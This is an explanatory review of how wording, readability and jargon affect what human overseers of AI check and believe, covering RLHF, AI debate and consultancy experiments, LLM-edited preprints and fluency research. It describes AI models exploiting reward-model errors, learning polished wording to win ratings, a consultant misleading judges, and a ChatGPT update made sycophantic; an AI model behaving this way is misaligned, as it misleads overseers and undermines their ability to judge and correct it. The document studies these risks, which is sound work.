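# How the readability and quotability of arguments affect which claims human overseers engage with

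## How human judgments of arguments are used to oversee AI

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers judge what an AI system produces, and developers use those judgments to correct, train or approve the system. Much of what overseers read is argument, such as an answer with its reasons, a case for one side of a question, or a report on an experiment. They rarely have time to check every claim, and the wording of a text may affect which claims they check and what they believe and reward. When wording changes any of this while the content stays the same, the effect is a presentation bias. One worry is that overseers give an argument attention because it is in polished or quotable English, and would overlook the same argument in awkward English. Another is that a model trained on such judgments learns to polish its wording.

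Overseers work in several roles. A rater scores or compares a model's responses, usually to produce training data. A debate judge reads two opposing arguments and decides which is right. A reviewer assesses a whole paper or report and recommends whether to accept it. Most of the reviewers studied were scientists judging other scientists' papers, with no AI involved. Their decisions are still relevant because peer reviewers also lack the time to check all of a technical argument, and because the best experiments on language come from peer review.

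### From a preference to a training signal

Raters' opinions usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, tasks that involved no reading. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and people are far too slow to score them all. The researchers therefore trained a second model, now called a reward model, to predict the contractors' choices, and used its predictions as the score. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

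Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from every pair. Finally, the language model responded to further prompts, the reward model scored the responses without a person having to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. Raters clearly preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3. They preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

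The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so it predicts that raters will choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

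Training searches for scores that make the raters' choices likely under this formula. For each pair, the reward model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the error is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same data equally well. The formula also has no term for why a rater chose A. If A and B made the same claims on the same evidence, and 73 raters in 100 chose A for its smoother sentences, the reward model would still learn to score A about one point higher.

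Real pairs of responses rarely differ in only one way. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence, then added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's response, probably because it had the right name, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the recorded preference counts in favor of all three qualities.

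Raters often disagree. On the InstructGPT project, two contractors agreed about which response was better roughly 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that 10% of human answers were random. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but preferences that most raters share do not, and these could include a preference for certain kinds of wording.

Developers know that reward models make mistakes, so they limit how far the language model can move in pursuit of a high score. For a prompt x and a response y, the usual objective is the average of

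r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability under the model from before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets its strength. The penalty restrains the exploitation of errors in the reward model. It does not correct them.

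Human raters are no longer the only source of such signals. Liu and colleagues also cover training in which another AI model supplies the preferences, training on rewards that a program can verify, and direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model. Still, Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The company thinks this signal probably helped to make the model more sycophantic.

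### Debate and consultancy

RLHF works only as well as the rater can judge. For questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each system learns to maximise its chance of winning, and one side's win is the other's loss. To save human time, a reward model can learn to predict the verdicts and judge most of the debates. A debate judge's decisions can therefore train a model through a reward model, as raters' preferences do in RLHF.

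Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge hears nothing about beaches or summer temperatures in Alaska. A complete comparison would cover every such consideration, but a debate follows a single line of argument that the debaters pick. Irving and colleagues argue that one line can be enough if the debaters are strong, because a losing side with a better objection would have used it.

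The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical question. It also raises several doubts about the judge. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge may hold on to a falsehood they find agreeable whatever the other side replies. Under the rules, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, but a judge who has heard one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point may go on believing the first after the second is shown to be misleading. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could help a capable judge past the limits of their own reasoning but could also make a biased judge's errors worse. The essay presents this as only an intuition and calls for experiments on people to test it.

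Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one side, to find out what the second debater contributes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy. Its judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. In each consultancy, one expert who had read the story argued for one of two answers and could reveal short quotations from it. The judge could reply and ask questions for as long as seemed useful before deciding. The expert was assigned an answer at random, so half of the time it was the wrong one.

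Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a single non-expert must evaluate a more knowledgeable source that may be unreliable. The consultant misleads because it is instructed to, whereas a model in RLHF is rewarded for sounding truthful if raters cannot tell true responses from false ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLHF, since an ordinary model may be right much more than half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this problem with an open form of consultancy, in which the consultant defends an answer it produced itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer. Because the judge sees both cases but no rebuttals, comparing the results with those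 of a real debate measures how much the rebuttals help.

Debate has done better than consultancy in some experiments with human judges. In the story experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates between AI systems raised people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain. These experiments compare protocols, so they don't show how a change of style would affect judgments. Work such as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies that question, looking at styles that include padding and professional-sounding jargon.

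### Engagement, belief and verdict

An argument's wording could affect an overseer's engagement, beliefs and verdict, which are easy to confuse. An overseer engages with a claim by checking, quoting or answering it, whether or not they agree. Their beliefs are what they take to be true, and how firmly. Their verdict is the final score, choice or recommendation.

Suppose a debater argues, "The museum is open this Monday. Monday is a public holiday, and the museum opens on every public holiday." One judge engages with the claim about the date by looking at a calendar, and rejects it because Monday is an ordinary working day. A second judge looks up the museum's rules, correctly confirms that it opens on every public holiday, and concludes that it will be open on Monday. But that conclusion depends just as much on the date, which the second judge never checked.

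The debater could instead word the rule more memorably, as "No public holiday ever shuts its doors", and leave the remark about Monday unchanged. The argument would still make the same claims. If more judges then looked up the rule and fewer checked a calendar, the new wording would have shifted their attention away from the false claim about Monday, making the error less likely to be caught.

A judge's verdict can also differ from what the judge believes. The judge with the calendar might still think that the museum is open, perhaps from having visited on a Monday, but give the win to an opponent who pointed out the mistake about the date. An instruction to reward the most useful true statement would justify that. Raters' verdicts depend on their instructions too. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when they were labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness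 in the final evaluations. A rater who spotted a false detail in a helpful response could therefore rank it first during training and mark it down during evaluation without any change of belief.

Most preference data record only which response the rater preferred. The InstructGPT contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained made-up information, which give some evidence of what a rater noticed, but the reward model learned from the rankings. If clumsy wording led a rater to skip a sound argument, the data would show only that the response was ranked lower.

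Debate experiments can also record how a judge's beliefs change. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer at every turn. When a judge ended the session, the current probabilities became the verdict. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round, which rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged endless questioning. Going from 70% to 90% on the correct answer was worth about seven extra rounds. Even so, judges often stopped early. In 33% of their mistakes, they had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the final decision.

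Elasky and colleagues examined engagement most directly, though their judges were AI models, not people. An AI critic commented on another model's solution to a coding or logic problem, and the researchers examined whether the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise. Debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, it made no difference, and the judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had commented, with drops of tens of percentage points. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the drop in checking may be only part of the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

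## When preferring clear writing is a bias and when it is sound judgment

The most direct way to measure a presentation bias is to compare two versions of one argument that make the same claims on the same evidence in different words, called a content-matched pair. A researcher randomly assigns each overseer to read one version, then records which claims they check, what they come to believe and what verdict they reach. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. If 70% of overseers accept the polished version and 58% accept the awkward one, the presentation bias is 12 percentage points.

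It is harder to say whether the judges were wrong to respond to the wording. The researcher made the two versions equally sound, but each judge sees only one and does not know how it was produced. Outside the experiment, authors choose their own words, and careful authors may choose better ones. Trusting well-written arguments could therefore appear as a bias in the experiment and still make a judge right more often elsewhere.

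Psychologists have a similar dispute about framing. People rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die. Many decision researchers call this irrational because it violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should get the same response. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) reply in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still convey different information. For example, if doctors tend to mention survival when the rate is better than usual, a patient who hears the survival rate can infer that it is probably better than usual.

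McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options. Suppose a rater gives accuracy between two and three times as much weight as clarity. A response that scores 5 for both is better than one that scores 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, whatever the exact weight. But if the second response scores 7.5 for clarity, which one is better depends on the exact weight. The rater may not have an exact weight, in which case either choice would be reasonable.

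Whether a preference for clear writing is a bias also depends on what the overseer is asked. A rater choosing the more helpful response can reasonably count clarity as part of helpfulness, but a debate judge deciding which side is right can use clarity only as evidence of correctness.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some prose is so awkward that its claim is unclear. "All the samples did not pass the test" could mean that every sample failed or that only some did. An editor who changes it to "None of the samples passed the test" has picked one reading, so a reviewer who trusts the new sentence more may be responding to its content. Sarah Fisher, a researcher at University College London, argues that discussions of description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should get the same response, have paid too little attention to whether people can recognise two descriptions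 as equivalent. People who cannot may respond differently without being irrational. An author who meant "none" is still at a disadvantage because of their English, but comparing these two sentences cannot measure presentation bias. A better awkward version would be "No one of the samples has passed the test", which is clumsy but clear.

A shorter version can also drop a qualification. "The drug halved the risk of stroke" is easier to read and repeat than "The drug halved the risk of stroke in patients over 70", but it claims more. A reader who prefers it is choosing a different claim and may be mistaken about the content. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns in *The seductions of clarity* that oversimplified ideas can feel especially clear, and that manipulators can produce this feeling more easily because they don't have to be accurate. A fair test of brevity's effect has to keep the qualification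 in both versions.

The last case is a proof with each step on its own numbered line. More readers accept it than a messier version with the same steps, because they can follow it. The definition counts this as a presentation bias, though the layout seems more like an aid to judgment. Repeating the experiment with flawed proofs could show which it is. Suppose that with the messy layout, judges accept 60% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones. If the tidy layout changes these figures to 80% and 20%, it is helping judges find errors. If it changes them to 75% and 55%, judges have only become more lenient. Acceptance of sound proofs rises in both cases, so an experiment without flawed proofs could not distinguish them.

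### The argument that good writing is evidence of good thinking

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2025) argues that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. Some premises of his argument are much stronger than others.

In "Good Writing," Paul Graham argues that revising sentences to sound better also improves the ideas. While laying out his first book, he sometimes had to shorten a section by one line, and he always liked the new version better. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects, where the shakes are arbitrary but gravity lets the objects settle only into a tighter arrangement. Similarly, a writer who fixes an awkward sentence will not accept a change that makes it less true. This argument assumes an honest writer, since a consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer would accept a less truthful sentence if it was more convincing.

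Graham also says that smooth prose makes mistakes easier to notice when he rereads parts of an essay 50 or 100 times. Clear prose might help a judge catch errors for the same reason. Nguyen gives a reason to expect the opposite. He hypothesizes that because people cannot investigate everything, they often treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. A reader who has that feeling too early would stop before finding the flaw. The benefit to the writer also comes from rereading, which an author can skip by having an AI system smooth the sentences.

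Graham also argues that good prose has the natural rhythm of a train of thought, so a sentence that sounds right probably fits the idea. But a good liar can reason consistently from a false premise. In Graham's example, immigrants really would be taking natives' jobs if the number of jobs in a country were fixed. He concedes that good-sounding writing is only more likely to be internally consistent, and that consistency leads to truth when the writer is honest, which overseers often cannot assume.

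Graham is more confident that clumsily written work has usually got its ideas wrong than that well-written work is true. Anyone who marks down awkward English as a sign of poor reasoning relies on this premise, which is the weakest in his argument because a person can reason well and still write badly in a second language. Graham also makes an exception for writing that describes ideas developed in some other way, such as a paper about an experiment. That exception would cover much of what scientific reviewers read.

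Even if good thinkers write better, their writing is useful evidence of good thinking only when poor thinkers find it hard to imitate. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains this with signaling theory, which economists use to study how actions that take effort reveal hidden qualities. Suppose a polished essay takes a strong thinker 4 units of effort and a weak thinker 12. If the reward is worth 10 units, only the strong thinker will write one, so polish distinguishes the two. If AI makes the essay take both writers the same effort, polish no longer distinguishes them. If AI halves the effort for each, to 2 and 6, polish can still distinguish them, but only when the reward is worth between 2 and 6. A reward of 10 would now lead both to write one.

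### What AI editing does to the evidence

Suppose a judge expects half of all arguments to be sound, and that 60% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones are well written. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, 60 and 30 will be well written. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a well-written argument is sound:

P(sound | well written) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Of the 90 well-written arguments, 60 are sound, so good writing raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 67%. Bad writing lowers it to 36%, since 40 of the 110 badly written arguments are sound. A judge who accepted every well-written argument and rejected the rest would be right 65% of the time without checking any claims.

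Now suppose that AI editing makes 95% of both kinds well written. Of 190 well-written arguments, 95 are sound, so good writing should leave the probability at 50%. A judge who keeps the old rule will be too confident in nearly every argument and right only half of the time. The judge will also underrate the ten arguments that are still awkward, giving each a 36% chance of being sound when the true figure is 50%. If people with weak arguments used AI more, so that 90% of unsound arguments but only 60% of sound ones were well written, good writing should even lower the probability that an argument is sound, to 40%.

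Clear writing is also more useful as evidence when the judge has checked less of the argument. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes a similar point about a speaker's reputation. A listener can reasonably trust a famous geologist over a delinquent teenager when each makes a bare assertion about rocks, but once the listener fully understands their arguments, knowing who is speaking adds little. Likewise, a judge who has verified every step of a proof no longer needs the prose as a clue to whether it is correct. Overseers with little time have more use for such clues, but they get few from a language model that writes almost everything fluently.

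Something close to this example happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. In April 2023 the company gave some users a tool that wrote application letters tailored to each job. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than five million applications from before and after the launch. The tool helped most where workers had previously written less tailored letters, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell more among experienced employers, and employers overall gave more weight to workers' reputations on the site. The employers did revise their rule, although the new one may favor established workers over newcomers.

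Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to test whether the old rule was sound. Before language models were common, workers who sent more tailored applications were more likely to complete the job, and a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved the chance of getting hired as much as a $26 lower bid. Once they were common, tailoring no longer predicted completion. In a simulation where applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Tailoring a letter to a job is different from writing clearly, so these results support the general mechanism more than any conclusion about readability.

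### Evidence from two million preprints

The largest study of this change in science is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It uses 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and several other fields), 676,000 from SSRN (social science) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

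To detect the use of large language models (LLMs), they first sampled abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them typical word frequencies for human and machine sentences. For each later abstract, they estimated α, the share of sentences that an LLM had modified. They chose the α that made the sentences most probable under the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ

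where P is a sentence's probability under the human word frequencies and Q its probability under the machine ones. They counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample from arXiv, but only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of a third method.

They measured the complexity of the writing as the negative of Flesch Reading Ease, a standard readability score. Longer sentences and words with more syllables raise complexity, so an abstract with higher complexity is harder to read. They measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by mid-2024.

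Among papers with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, with reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. It also appeared for promotional language but was much weaker for sentence length, so vocabulary seems to account for most of it.

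The effects are small. Regression results in the supplement to Kusumegi and colleagues' paper imply that on arXiv, after adjusting for field and month, a 20-point increase in complexity (about an extra quarter of a syllable per word) goes with roughly 4% higher odds of publication for ordinary papers and 4% lower odds for LLM-assisted ones. They conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. But their results do not show that reviewers ever rewarded clarity, since harder-to-read papers did better before LLMs.

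They also found that authors posted more preprints after they began to use LLMs. Compared with similar authors who did not use them, they posted 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for people who were probably not native English speakers. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted about 89% more on both bioRxiv and SSRN, compared with 40% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The gap on arXiv was smaller. Names and institutions are a rough guide to someone's first language, and the figures don't measure the quality of the papers. The results fit the idea that LLMs make it easier to write in English, but they don't show whether reviewers had undervalued these authors before. An experiment in which economists judged papers with and without language editing comes closer to testing that.

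Publication is a limited measure of quality. Good papers posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review, and review speeds differ between fields, so the researchers adjusted for both. Some authors never submit to a journal. The method for tracing publications also misses some. A manual check of 50 SSRN preprints with no match found that five had been published.

Who used LLMs, and how, may also explain part of the reversal. The detector probably misses authors who heavily edited the LLM's text, so the LLM-assisted group may contain a large share of authors who took less care. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that LLM assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality. Its sample comes from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, so it leaves out many papers that journals rejected.

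The most serious problem is that publication and review scores are themselves reviewers' judgments. If difficult words impress reviewers, papers that use them will get published more often even when the research is no better. The negative relation for LLM-assisted papers could have a similar cause, if reviewers recognised the style and distrusted it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment on research summaries, found that readers could not reliably identify LLM-assisted text. They often became suspicious when nobody had disclosed how an abstract was written, even if a person had written all of it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked people to edit abstracts for submission and found that the belief that an AI had written the text influenced the editing more than its actual quality did. Reviewers with similar suspicions could have given sound research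 lower scores because its vocabulary sounded like AI, which would be a presentation bias.

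## Whether text that is easy to read seems more true

Readability is how easily a text's intended readers can read and understand it. Formulas estimate it from features that a computer can count. Flesch Reading Ease, the score that Kusumegi and colleagues applied to preprint abstracts, uses the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

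A higher score means easier text. For an experiment on long words, the psychologist Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate school applications with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. One applicant wrote, "I want to understand what the novel has meant in different literary periods." The altered version was, "I desire to comprehend what the narrative has represented in numerous literary periods." Both have 13 words, but the original has 23 syllables and the altered version has 28:

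206.835 − 1.015 × 13 − 84.6 × 23/13 ≈ 44

206.835 − 1.015 × 13 − 84.6 × 28/13 ≈ 11

By coincidence, *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* reports almost the same two scores for real texts, about 44 for general writing on Covid-19 and about 11 for misinformation about it. The paper suggests that difficult language makes false claims sound expert, but it measured only the texts, not what readers believed.

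The formula doesn't account for word order, so "The dog bit the man" scores the same as "Man the bit dog the." It also doesn't account for who is reading. A biologist has no trouble with "mitochondria", even though it has five syllables.

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease or difficulty a reader has while taking in a text, and it can change even when the words stay the same. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list sources of ease that include the contrast between text and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting and, in speech, a familiar accent. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of identifying what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what it means. Faded print reduces perceptual fluency, while a convoluted sentence mostly reduces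 conceptual fluency.

Many psychologists think that fluency, the ease with which a text is processed, affects belief because readers feel this ease and take it as a sign that the text is true. Readers rarely know exactly why something felt easy, so they may respond to a statement printed in dark ink the same way they respond to one that fits everything they know. If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem more true.

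### Colour contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

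Later work suggested that ease of reading matters most when it comes as a surprise, for example when a clear statement follows several faint ones. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested whether high-contrast statements seem more true, and whether the effect is stronger just after a switch from low contrast. They ran two online experiments, one of them preregistered, and varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast before it switched. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did affect processing, but they did not rate those statements as more true, even just after a switch. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with published ones in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

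Faster reading shows only that the text was easier to process. Participants may not have felt the difference, or they may have felt it but not used it to judge whether the text was true. Either way, contrast is a poor basis for predicting that readable prose will seem true.

The result is weaker evidence about prose itself. Vogel, Silva and colleagues, in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, cite research in which conceptual fluency affected judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency did. Rewriting a clumsy sentence mainly makes its meaning easier to grasp, so it could affect belief even if changing the text's colour does not. Much of the evidence for the effect of conceptual fluency comes from experiments on repetition.

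### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. The usual explanation is that the old statements are easier to process the second time.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimate that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

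Before a correction for small studies, the estimate was 0.57, according to the supplement by Ye and colleagues. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, probably in part because small studies that found nothing were less likely to appear in print. The researchers therefore fitted a line to the results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error is large for small, noisy studies and would be zero for a perfectly precise one. The estimate for a perfectly precise study is b₀, which gives the corrected figure of 0.37.

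Some researchers doubt that anyone can combine these studies properly. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* but abandoned it because many papers left out the statistics it needed. Ye and colleagues filled such gaps with estimates, including 136 missing standard deviations among 366 results. When they tried the lowest and highest plausible values, the corrected effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so the missing figures probably don't explain the effect. The effect was also larger for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41) than for news headlines (0.17).

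These experiments are only indirect evidence about style. The repeated and new statements are equally readable and differ only in whether participants have seen them before. Repetition can also affect belief in ways that good prose does not. Under a rival explanation called referential theory, repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, and the statement seems true because those links are coherent. Someone reading a polished sentence for the first time would not have links strengthened by earlier readings of it.

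Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.63 in studies that repeated a statement's meaning in different words and 0.36 in studies that kept the wording the same. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording. Still, people seem to respond to a familiar idea even when the sentence is new, which is hard to explain by the ease of reading particular words.

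Overseers may also be less susceptible than most participants, because debate judges and reviewers are supposed to assess claims from the start. When people had to judge whether each statement was true on first reading it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. When they did an unrelated task instead, such as rating how interesting each statement was, the effect was 0.42. But the protection appears to wear off after about two days, so it may not help a reviewer who reads a paper one week and writes the report the next.

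### Whether true statements are easier to process

Taking ease as a sign of truth would be reasonable if true statements were easier to process. Psychologists tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. In the first, participants rated true statements as easier to read than false ones. A larger, preregistered replication found the same effect, but not for statements whose truth participants did not know. In further experiments, people found correct calculations easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones.

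These results suggest that people find a statement easier to read because they already believe it. Someone who finds "7 × 8 = 56" easier to read than "7 × 8 = 54" is using arithmetic they have already learned. When a claim was unfamiliar, how easy it felt to read did not indicate whether it was true, and overseers most need help with unfamiliar claims.

The experiments compared true statements with false ones. They do not test Graham's argument that people who think clearly also write more clearly, because that would require comparing careful writers with careless ones.

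### Long words and jargon

When Oppenheimer surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In his experiments, however, complicated language made writers seem less intelligent.

| What Oppenheimer changed | Participants | What they rated | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words in applications with their longest synonyms | 71 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
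| Used a simpler or more complex translation of Descartes, naming Descartes to half of the readers | 39 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 if named, 4.7 if not | 5.6 if named, 4.0 if not |
| Replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter synonyms | 85 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Printed an application in a clear or a hard-to-read font | 51 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
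| Printed an application with normal or low toner | 27 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer's explanation for the last result is that readers can see when a printer is low on toner, so they know the difficulty is not the author's fault and overcorrect for it. This fits the idea that people use ease of reading as evidence unless they can see that it is irrelevant, but 27 participants are too few to establish it.

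The other results are also weaker than they look. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the main test in the application experiment, but the F statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. A simpler test, the correlation between complexity and ratings, does give a p-value below 0.05. The font result relies on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach.

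The versions also don't match exactly in content. One applicant hoped to become "a more solid citizen", which the thesaurus turned into "a firmer substantial citizen", and readers could reasonably think less of someone who wrote that. Oppenheimer anticipated this objection and replaced long words with shorter ones in the dissertation abstract. The version with shorter words scored higher, so mechanical substitution doesn't always make prose worse. But this substitution changed "institutional development" to "societal advance", which means something slightly different. No participants rated whether what they read was true.

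An experiment with 650 people supports his conclusion more directly. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) found that jargon made a text about new technology harder to process and its readers more resistant to persuasion. *Don't dumb it down* reviews earlier experiments in which defining the terms did not prevent this. A reader who resists a text because it is difficult may never engage with its claims.

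Jargon can also help an argument, particularly a bad one. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. Some read circular explanations, which only restate what they are meant to explain. One explained why some candy gives off sparks: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A version with jargon read, "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." Participants found the jargon version harder to understand but more satisfying.

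Replacing plain words with jargon in this way raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.40 points on the rating scale but made them seem less comprehensible, by 0.48 points. Adding jargon to the plain text raised satisfaction by 0.68. With complete explanations, which covered each step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no clear difference to satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon reduced it by 0.39.

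Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Even invented terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had this effect, so readers cannot have been learning anything from the terms. After participants had to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points.

This conflicts with the simplest fluency account, under which harder text should always be rated worse. It is also a bad sign for oversight, because jargon raised the ratings of empty explanations but not of complete ones, which narrowed the difference between them. The tidy layout in the earlier example similarly led judges to accept more flawed proofs. However, the participants here were laypeople rating how satisfying short explanations were, and an overseer checking a longer argument might notice that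 a term adds nothing to the explanation.

Expertise may not be enough to protect readers from appealing but bad explanations. Related research studies how irrelevant neuroscience makes psychological explanations more appealing. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, experts were no better than non-experts at telling good explanations from bad ones.

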